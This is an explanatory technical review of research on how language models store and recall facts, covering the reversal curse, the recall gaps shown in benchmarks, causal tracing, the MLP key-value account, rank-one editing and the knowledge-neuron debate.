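Word order limits recall too. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 models on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each written in 30 paraphrases that kept the description before the name. Given a description, the largest model produced the right name 96.7% of the time, but given a name, it produced the right description only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences put the name first, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained direction and 0.0% in reverse.

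When the model had learned a fact with the name first, the correct name was no more probable after the description than a random name from the training set. Larger models did no better. Including other facts in both orders, which might have taught the model that such statements can be reversed, didn't help either. The failure affects only facts that a model has to retrieve from its weights. If "A is B" is in the prompt, it can easily infer "B is A".

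Berglund and colleagues also tested real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it could identify the celebrity child only 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training data, and GPT-4's later training may have made it reluctant to discuss private individuals. But Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

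Training these models on a fact in one order did not raise the probability of the answer in the other order, as it would have if they stored facts like a database, which can look up a triple from either end. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" changes the model's internal representation of A so that it carries information about B. The training step doesn't reward a matching change to B, because the model never has to predict A from B. The biographies follow the same rule. A model learns to predict later words from earlier ones, so it can answer a question that supplies the earlier words.

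Later work supports this explanation by changing what the model has to predict. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. It also reports that a new training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and got much better results on reversed questions. They argue that the problem persists in large models because many facts are rare even in trillions of tokens.

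Using context from both sides does not solve the problem by itself, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model like BERT on their biographies, it could answer questions about birth dates and fields of study but did badly on most other attributes. Training links a hidden word to whichever other words help the model predict it. The model can predict a hidden "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it, so training does little to connect the city with the person.

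### Recognising an answer

Models are often better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one. This is called the *generation-verification gap*. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced it by training eight open models on ten paraphrases of each of 150 invented facts. Every model learned to accept right answers and reject wrong ones before it learned to give the answer itself. For a while, a model could tell whether Hoibalbali was the cure for an invented disease but could not name the cure. After further training on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to produce the answers, while their judgements got worse more slowly and levelled off at a higher score.

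A question that asks for the cure contains only one name, so the model has to generate the second name token by token. If the question proposes a cure, it contains both names and the model only has to detect that they belong together, for which a weak link may be enough. A model that can no longer produce a fact may therefore still store it.

Davidson and colleagues also replaced the answers in the training sentences with new ones and continued training. The models switched to the new answers when asked a question, but still accepted the old answers as correct along with the new ones. Training apparently added a link without removing the earlier one, which makes sense because no sentence said the old answer was now wrong. But the models may also have been responding to two names that had appeared together in training, which would be closer to familiarity than to a belief about the cure.

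The same pattern appears to hold in larger models. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash about past share-index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers, which they chose as examples of high, medium and low web coverage. For older or less covered events, the models could neither produce nor judge the answers. As coverage increased, the models first got better at judging answers, and their ability to produce them caught up later.

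### Encoded but out of reach

All these experiments, except the last one and the one on celebrities, taught models invented facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how many real facts models have encoded but can't recall. They tested 13 models from OpenAI and Google on WikiProfile, their benchmark of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

A model counted as having encoded a fact if it passed either of two tests. Both gave it the source text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. In one, it had to continue the text, and in the other, it had to answer a question added at the end. A fact counted as known, meaning the model could recall it in either direction, only if the model passed four questions asked without the source text. Two wordings of one question asked for the entity that comes later in the source, and two wordings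 of the reverse question asked for the earlier one. The model attempted each question eight times and passed it if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

They asked the four questions with and without "thinking", in which a model writes intermediate text before it answers. The figures are percentages of all facts.

| Model | Encoded | Recalled without thinking | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but not recalled |
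|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but between a quarter and a third of all facts were ones they had encoded and could not recall without thinking. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the model could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts it had not encoded. Size mainly affected encoding. The 1B version of Gemma 3 had not encoded 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27B version, but the larger version could not recall many of the additional facts it had encoded.

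These numbers depend heavily on the encoding test, and 100 words of source text may let a model work out an answer it has never stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by selecting answers that the context does not give away. Gemma 3 1B's low score also shows that most answers are not obvious. But a large model can infer much more from the same text, so a small model's failure does not rule out guessing by GPT-5. A stronger control would put invented facts, or facts from after training ended, into similar passages and count how often large models got them right.

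*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test with much less context, which supplies only the first token of the answer and has the model produce the rest. As a control, the test also supplies wrong first tokens from answers of the same type to which the model had assigned equal probability beforehand.

The definitions also create part of the gap. Suppose a model had a 95% chance of passing any question about any fact, in any context, with independent results. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tests for 99.75% of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 81%. The gap would be about 18 points, even though every question is equally hard. In practice, results for the same fact are correlated, which makes the effect smaller.

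In published figures, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when tested on the two direct questions, 74% on the two reverse questions and about 65% when it had to pass all four. Counting only the direct questions would roughly halve GPT-5's recall failures, from 35% to 17% of encoded facts. The popular summary that models can't recall a third of the facts they store therefore partly reflects failures on reversed questions, though a 17% failure rate is still substantial.

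The same caution applies to rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of these encoded facts, it could recall 84.6% from the most visited pages and 63.3% from the least visited. Calderon and colleagues take this much wider gap as evidence that rare facts are mainly hard to recall rather than missing. In the simple model above, though, lowering the chance of passing each question from 95% to 90% reduces the encoding score by less than one point and the recall score by about 16. A modest, general weakness on rare facts could therefore look like a specific problem with recall.

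Across 104 comparisons between questions worded close to the source text and natural rephrasings, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall scores. Rephrasing could still have made individual facts easier or harder to recall, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that these models mostly store facts as single memorised sentences. The direction of the question mattered more than its wording.

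The direction of the question stopped mattering when the models could choose from four options. For nine of the 13 models, reverse questions were then slightly easier than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one. A one-way link would explain the result just as well. For example, one reverse question asks which band the bassist Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again. With "Love and Money" among the options, a model can recall the bassist from the band, which is the order in the source text, and check whether he matches the question.

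### Recall through reasoning

Reasoning helps models with mathematics because it lets them work in steps, but it also helps with questions that have no steps to work through, such as where Oasis played their first gig. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) investigated why. The study used three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off and two sets of 1,000 factual questions, nearly all of which ask for a single fact. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to find the right answer at least once, even when allowed 100 attempts. In some cases, the share of questions they got right at least once nearly doubled. Reasoning helped no more with questions labelled as complex than with simple ones, though few questions were labelled as complex.

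Some of the benefit of reasoning comes from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Using the sentence only once helped less, so switching the model into its reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain. On one set, performance declined when the filler exceeded about 2,000 tokens.

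The content of the reasoning also matters. In one experiment, researchers extracted the facts a model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer, and supplied the rest to the same model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning and worked considerably better than filler of similar length. In one example, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly. When given the list of the first nine kings that it had produced while reasoning, it correctly named Birendra.

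This is close to what the biography experiments would predict. A model that learned the kings from lists may have linked the tenth to the nine before him, so writing out those nine recreates the cue missing from the question. This doesn't explain why meaningless filler also helps. Perhaps retrieving a fact sometimes takes more processing than one pass through the layers allows.

Models do not fully use this ability by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models recalled more when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. It also reports that reinforcement learning could improve their recall further.

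A model that writes its own cues also risks getting them wrong. When every fact Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned in its reasoning was correct, its final answers were right 41.4% of the time on the first set of questions and 71.1% on the second. When at least one was false, these figures fell to 26.4% and 32.2%. Hard questions probably produce both false facts and wrong answers, which inflates the difference, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question.

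## Facts as key-value lookups in the MLP layers

The biography experiments suggest that a fact becomes usable when a model links it to a person's name. The most influential account places this link in the MLP layers. On this account, the hidden state at the last token of a name acts as a *key*. The MLP weights map this key to a *value*, a vector that raises the scores of words associated with the name. This kind of storage is called an *associative memory*. Because the weights supply the facts, the hidden state for Lindgren only has to identify her.

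*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives an idealised example. In "Michael Jordan plays", an attention head first copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". The first matrix of an MLP layer detects that both names are present. The second matrix then adds vectors for playing basketball and for the Chicago Bulls to the hidden state. Another attention head carries this information to the last word, where the model makes its prediction.

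### Keys and values in an MLP layer

This reading of the MLP layer goes back largely to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They write the layer, leaving out some constants, as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the incoming hidden state, K and V are the two weight matrices, and f sets negative numbers to zero. If kᵢ is a row of K and vᵢ is the matching row of V, the same formula becomes

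FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The layer takes the dot product of the hidden state with each key. The result is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and it determines how much of that key's value the layer adds to the output.

To find out what activates the keys, Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. For each of 160 randomly chosen keys, they found the 25 training passages that activated it most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers, the patterns mostly concerned wording, such as passages ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often concerned topics, such as television shows.

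The values were less clear than the keys. Geva and colleagues turned each value into a ranking of words, much as the logit lens does with hidden states. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the passage that activated the key most strongly in up to 3.5% of cases. This is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance, but too low for a dependable lookup.

These patterns are also much broader than a fact about one person. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the pairs in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value in that layer. If MLP layers hold facts, each fact is probably a combination of many pairs.

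The formula alone is not evidence for the account, because it fits any matrix multiplication. Beckmann points out that one can read the same arithmetic either as retrieving stored vectors or as combining inputs to detect a pattern. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) similarly shows that one can rewrite any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a key-value memory of its training examples.

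### A memory in one matrix

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, proposed a version of the account in which many facts share the same weights. They treat the layer's whole pattern of activations, f(x · Kᵀ), as a single key, and the second matrix as the memory that turns keys into values. The idea of using a matrix this way dates from 1972. To store a set of keys and values, one multiplies each value by its key and adds up the results:

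W = Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ

Multiplying this matrix by one of the stored keys gives

Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ · kⱼ) + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ · kⱼ), where the sum covers every i other than j

The first term is the value we want. The second is *interference* from the other facts, which disappears if all the keys are at right angles to each other.

A small example shows what happens when they are not. Suppose each key has two numbers, and each value has three, which are the scores for Paris, Rome and Seattle. We store three landmarks:

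- Eiffel Tower: key (1, 0), value (1, 0, 0) for Paris
- Colosseum: key (0, 1), value (0, 1, 0) for Rome
- Space Needle: key (0.8, 0.6), value (0, 0, 1) for Seattle

The Space Needle's key resembles the Eiffel Tower's, as it might if the model represents both as towers. In this simple case, W has one row per city, and the row is just the key of that city's landmark. Multiplying W by each key gives these scores:

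| Key | Paris | Rome | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Colosseum | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Space Needle | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |

The right city scores highest every time, despite some interference. Now we add the Louvre, with the key (0.8, −0.6) and the value for Paris. The Paris row becomes (1.8, −0.6). For the Space Needle, Paris now scores 1.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.08, which is higher than Seattle's score of 1, so the memory returns the wrong city. Neither Parisian landmark would have caused this error alone.

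Keys in real models have thousands of numbers, which makes it much easier to keep them from overlapping. Training can also find better weights than the plain sum. Meng and colleagues assume that W comes close to minimising the total error over all the stored pairs. Such weights can cancel much of the interference between keys that do overlap.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues developed *causal tracing* to find where GPT-2 XL looks up a fact. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt.

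1. In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers save all the hidden states and note the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" usually falls.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved hidden state, at one token and one layer. They then measure how far the probability recovers.

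The effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model forms its prediction there. Restoring only the MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

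As in other patching experiments, a restored state may help only by identifying the subject. To address this, Meng and colleagues restored hidden states as before but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers mostly kept it. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this difference. So an early state seems to help only if later MLP layers can process it, and that processing seems to be complete by the higher layers. This pattern is better evidence for a lookup than the size of any single effect.

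Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers add properties of the subject at the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the sum of these properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of these middle layers could hold any fact.

### Writing a new fact into the weights

If the second matrix of an MLP layer is an associative memory, it should be possible to change a fact by changing one key-value pair. Meng and colleagues tested this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

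Suppose we want the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The method first needs the key, k\*. It runs the model on the name after 50 short random texts and averages the activations inside the chosen MLP layer at the name's last token. It then searches for a value, v\*, that makes the model answer "Paris" when the layer outputs it. The search also tries to keep the model's predictions after "Space Needle is a" unchanged, so that the Space Needle remains a tower. Finally, the method changes the weights:

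Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, is the sum of kkᵀ over the existing keys. The new matrix returns exactly v\* for k\* and changes the output for existing keys as little as possible overall. The change is "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row.

In the example with three landmarks, before adding the Louvre, C⁻¹k\* is (0.4, 0.3). If v\* is (1, 0, 0), the rows of the new matrix are (1.16, 0.12) for Paris, (−0.48, 0.64) for Rome and (0, 0) for Seattle. The new matrix places the Space Needle in Paris and keeps the other two landmarks in their cities. As a side effect, the Colosseum's score for Rome drops from 1 to 0.64.

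Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of false facts they compiled for the purpose. The table shows the results of 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, as percentages. The second column of figures is for reworded prompts, and the third is for similar subjects for which the original answer is correct and should not change.

| Method | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Original answer preferred for similar subjects |
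|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary training on the new fact, one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| The same, with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

With the other methods, edits either failed to carry over to new wordings or spread the new answer to other subjects, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. In the first row, the unedited model already preferred the false answer in over a fifth of cases, so not every edit replaced a fact the model had stored.

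The edits also affected text they had not targeted. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. It described another physicist, Robert Millikan, much as it had before, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, roughly where causal tracing had found the strongest effects. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes a successor, MEMIT, as effective for up to 10,000 facts.

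### From a name to an answer in three stages

A model may have many facts about the Space Needle, so it also has to select the one that completes the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this selection in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (answer: "Apple"). They describe recall as a three-stage process.

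In the first stage, *subject enrichment*, the early MLP layers add many attributes of the subject to the hidden state at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues read this state with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was 4.1% for the average of the subject's input vectors in GPT-2 XL, so most of these words could not be read from the tokens themselves. The researchers also switched off attention or MLP updates in ten layers at a time and found that the early MLP layers were the main source of the attributes.

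This measure counts associated words, which do not always reflect facts. For Iron Man, the top words in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, they included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

The second stage, *relation propagation*, brings information about the relation to the end of the prompt. In the third, *attribute extraction*, attention uses this information to pick out the right attribute of the subject. The main evidence for the order of these stages comes from *attention knockout*, in which Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens in a band of neighbouring layers (nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J). Blocking the words that express the relation reduced the probability of the right answer by 35–45%. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%, with the largest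 effect in later layers. The order stayed the same when the relation and the subject swapped places in the prompt.

Geva and colleagues found that attention heads extracted the attribute in about 70% of predictions. These heads often stored mappings from subjects to attributes in their own weights, so some facts may lie partly in attention and not only in the MLP layers.

Later studies support the general picture but find the stages less distinct. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout experiment in English and other languages and found that information about both the subject and the relation reached the last token in layers 10–20. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that some information about the subject first moves to the words expressing the relation. A knockout that blocks only the direct route from the subject would not detect this.

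The prompts used for GPT-2 XL were apparently the same ones for which Saynova and colleagues later found that many answers were probably guesses. Averages over these prompts therefore mix recall with guessing, so later researchers traced different kinds of answers separately.

The location of the lookup may differ between model families. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran tracing and knockout experiments on 17 models, using 100 correctly completed facts for each. GPT and Llama models mostly fitted the MLP account. In models based on Qwen, restoring early attention had a larger effect, but the evidence is mixed. Keeping early attention corrupted while restoring a hidden state made little difference, which suggests that attention mattered less. Attention again appeared more important than the MLP layers only when Choe and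 colleagues switched the components off completely. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a review, still describes the MLP layers as the main site of factual recall.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues took the success of their edits as confirmation that tracing had found the right place. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on individual facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, an edit should work better in a layer with a strong tracing effect for that fact than in one with a weak effect.

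*Does Localization Inform Editing?* used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, then edited each one at several layers. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet edits in that range still worked. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

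One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. But they found much the same with other measures of success, including reworded prompts and effects on similar subjects. They also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. It did best when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which closely resembles tracing itself.

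Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers. This is plausible because the layers' contributions are added together. If later layers still contribute to "Seattle", a large enough contribution to "Paris" from an earlier layer can outweigh them. ROME searches for a value that changes the model's final answer, so it can succeed without removing the original fact or changing the weights that store it.

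Defenders of the MLP account can accept most of this, but they can no longer use successful edits as proof of where a fact is stored. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle layer could hold any fact, so they would expect an edit to work in several places, though they did not predict success outside the middle layers. Hase and colleagues regard tracing as informative about where hidden states carry a fact, which is a different question from where best to change the answer. They also credit tracing with drawing attention to the MLP layers at the subject's last token, where edits work better on average than at other tokens.

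Another objection is that edits change an answer without changing the stored fact. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction. A model edited to say that the Space Needle is in Paris does not name the Space Needle when asked about landmarks in Paris unless it is edited a second time. But facts learned through ordinary training show the same one-way pattern, known as the reversal curse, and the key-value account predicts it because an association runs from a key to a value.

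Edited models also tend to miss the consequences of a new fact. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still give its country as the United States. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on direct statements had a similar weakness, so an edit may create a genuine but shallow association. But pretrained models can often use well-known facts in reasoning. If they can't use edited facts in the same way, the edit has not reproduced everything that the model originally stored about the subject.

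### Memories built by hand

Some researchers have constructed MLP layers that store a given set of facts. The minimum size of such a layer depends on how many bits are needed to specify the facts. If each of F subjects has one of N possible answers, there are N to the power of F possible sets of facts, so identifying one set takes F × log₂ N bits. With a million possible answers, that is about 20 bits per fact. At the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, each fact would need about ten weights. If the number of possible answers grows along with the number of facts, the minimum size grows in proportion to F log F.

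Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, built layers that grow at this rate, provided the value vectors are well spread out. The layer's output only has to give the right answer a higher score than any other, not match the value vector exactly. The first part of the layer can therefore turn each key into a short code, which a random matrix then expands to full length. These layers needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than an earlier hand-built design, but normally trained layers needed about 20 times fewer still.

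Storing facts in a layer does not guarantee that a transformer can use them. Dugan and colleagues put their MLP layers into small one-layer transformers, which had to find one key among meaningless symbols and give the matching answer. To check that the transformer wasn't learning the facts elsewhere, they replaced the MLP with one that held different facts. The transformer's answers changed to match the new facts with over 99% accuracy. But this required changes to the transformer, including removing a step that real models depend on, in which a layer's output is added to the hidden state.

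They also found that spreading the value vectors more evenly let a layer store more facts with the same number of weights, but made the layer more sensitive to small changes in its input. Transformers then retrieved a smaller share of the stored facts.

The key that attention delivers to the MLP layer contains some noise, which can change the answer. In the landmark example, with only the first three landmarks stored, suppose the key for the Eiffel Tower arrives as (1, 0.4) instead of (1, 0). Paris still scores 1, but Seattle now scores 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04, so the answer is wrong even though the memory holds the fact. To be useful, a memory needs a *margin*, a large enough gap between the scores of the right answer and the best wrong one.

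Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, designed a simpler memory with this in mind. (A "Hebbian" memory adds up products of keys and values, like W above.) Their layer multiplies the input by each of two random matrices, multiplies the two results together number by number, and then applies a matrix that sums the products of values and transformed keys. It requires no training. This roughly squares the similarity between keys, which weakens small overlaps more than large ones.

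In the example with four landmarks, the Space Needle's overlap with the Eiffel Tower falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and its overlap with the Louvre from 0.28 to about 0.08. The score for Paris therefore falls from 1.08 to 0.72, and Seattle again has the highest score, at 1. A layer with this kind of multiplication can separate facts that would interfere with each other in a purely linear memory.

For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues proved that the smallest margin is at least

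1 − c√(F log F / (md))

where m is the width of the layer's middle step, d is the length of the hidden state and c is a constant. The 1 is the contribution of the right fact, and the rest is interference. To keep the margin above zero, md, which is proportional to the number of weights, has to grow like F log F. This matches the minimum from the counting argument, although the weights also need somewhat more precision as the number of facts grows. When keys or values crowd together, the cost goes up. A version that adapts its matrices to the facts needed 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP on its own, and at most 3 times as many inside a one-layer transformer.

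This design also allows clean edits. Using a one-layer model that stores facts about books and their authors, Garcia and colleagues replaced the whole MLP with one trained on a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the replacement scored 0.999 on a combined measure of accuracy and side effects, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. It worked so well because they had put all the facts into the MLP and frozen it before training the rest of the model. In a pretrained model with dozens of layers, nobody knows which weights to replace.

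The constructions show that an MLP layer can work as a lookup table at close to the best possible rate, but not that trained models use their layers this way. Garcia and colleagues also proved that one can rewrite almost any MLP as a Hebbian memory, but this includes layers that store no facts, so the proof doesn't show how trained models store them. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a plain-language account of the work, they say it is an open question how pretrained models store facts.

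### Keys in trained models

A simple linear memory works only if its keys are far enough apart. *How Linearly Associative are Memories in Large Language Models?* measures the angles between keys in GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B. The keys for randomly chosen tokens were close to right angles to each other, so a linear memory would have little interference. But the keys for subject tokens in factual prompts overlapped significantly more. These keys matter most for the key-value account, and their overlap means that changing one fact is likely to disturb others.

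Overlap can also help recall if entities with similar keys tend to share answers. In the landmark example, adding the Louvre spoils the answer for the Space Needle but raises the Eiffel Tower's score for Paris from 1 to 1.8. Overlap could even produce a correct answer about a landmark that the model has never stored. The angles between keys are not enough to tell whether an overlap helps or harms, because that also depends on the values.

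## Is a fact held by a few neurons or spread over many?

If one weight matrix can store many facts, as the key-value account proposes, each fact might be stored in its own small part of the matrix or spread across nearly all of it. Researchers usually frame this question in terms of neurons. A *neuron* in an MLP layer is one key-value pair, and its *activation* is the number that sets how much of that pair's value the layer adds to its output.

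### Four meanings of "distributed"

People who call facts "distributed" may mean that one fact depends on many neurons, many layers, or the hidden states at several tokens. They may also mean that many facts share the same weights. A fact can be distributed in one of these senses and local in the others.

In the previous section's memory of three landmarks, each number in a key is the activation of one neuron. The Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0), so a single neuron retrieves "Paris". The Space Needle's key is (0.8, 0.6), so its answer depends on two neurons. Both facts are local in layer and position, since the whole memory sits in one layer and acts at one token. But the neuron that retrieves the Eiffel Tower's location also helps to retrieve the Space Needle's. If we switch it off, the Eiffel Tower scores zero for every city, and the Space Needle scores 0.6 for Rome and 0.36 for Seattle, so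 both correct answers are lost. So even if removing a neuron breaks a fact, that doesn't show that the neuron is used only for that fact.

Real models spread recall over layers to some degree, because each layer adds its own contribution. *Summing Up the Facts* describes recalling a fact, such as which country the Colosseum is in, as the sum of several independent mechanisms that reinforce one another on the right answer. The number of neurons per fact is harder to establish.

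### Knowledge neurons

The best-known claim that the number is small comes from Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*. They studied the smaller version of BERT, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, using 27,738 facts with eight or nine templates each on average. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, they scored every neuron by its contribution to the right answer at the blank:

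Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αw̄)/∂w dα

Here w is the neuron's activation, w̄ is its normal value on this prompt, and P is the probability of "Dublin". The formula adds up the changes in probability as the activation rises from zero to normal. Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps. They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one, then discarded those shared by too few of the fact's templates. This should remove neurons that respond to only one wording.

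This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, which they called *knowledge neurons*. The procedure largely fixed that figure in advance, because they adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average lay between two and five.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for their high activation had almost no effect. The drop is to be expected, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. As the formula is written, a neuron's score equals the probability at its normal activation minus the probability at zero. The drop is also small enough that the right answer will often stay in first place, for example when its probability falls from 0.60 to 0.43.

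Better evidence comes from text that played no part in selecting the neurons. Dai and colleagues collected web passages mentioning both the subject and the object of a fact and blanked out the object. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these passages, compared with 0.019 on passages that mentioned only the subject and had a random word blanked out. But because the blanked words also differ, a neuron that promotes "Dublin" wherever that word is likely would show a similar difference without having anything to do with capitals. Their examples suggest that the neurons also respond to the relation, since those for Ireland's capital were very active on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" and much less active on a sentence calling Dublin an iconic destination. However, these are the most and least activating passages for one fact, so they illustrate the idea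 but don't test it.

Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the neurons' value vectors and adding eight times the new answer's. The model then ranked the new answer first in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. So editing about four of nearly 37,000 neurons was sometimes enough to change an answer, but usually not.

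Even in these results, facts share some neurons. Two facts with the same relation had an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons in common, compared with 0.09 for two facts with different relations. When Dai and colleagues erased the value vectors of the 20 neurons that came up most often for birthplaces, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) roughly doubled on birthplaces and rose by 1.1% on other relations. Some of the neurons are apparently tied to the relation more than to any one person or place.

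### The same method finds grammar

If the method picks out stored knowledge, it should give different results when there is no fact to recall. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to pairs such as "those horses" and the ungrammatical "that horses". In BERT, the method identified the same neuron for every noun tested with "these" or "those". It identified a second neuron for 93% of nouns with "this" and 75% with "that". By the measures Dai and colleagues had used, grammatical number was about as localised as facts were, and in the same upper layers.

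Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words that had not been used to find it, such as "several" and "multiple". It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which is grammatical before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more common before a plural. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The effect was also too weak to control the output, since switching off the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. In an evaluation of fact edits that Niu and colleagues cite, the success rate of the knowledge-neuron method ranged from 1.7% to 47.9%.

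Niu and colleagues then tested ROME, the editing method that rewrites one key-value pair. After an edit replaced "dentist" with "lawyer", GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. After another edit moved Canada's capital to Rome, the model still continued "Ottawa is" with "the capital of Canada". They conclude that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

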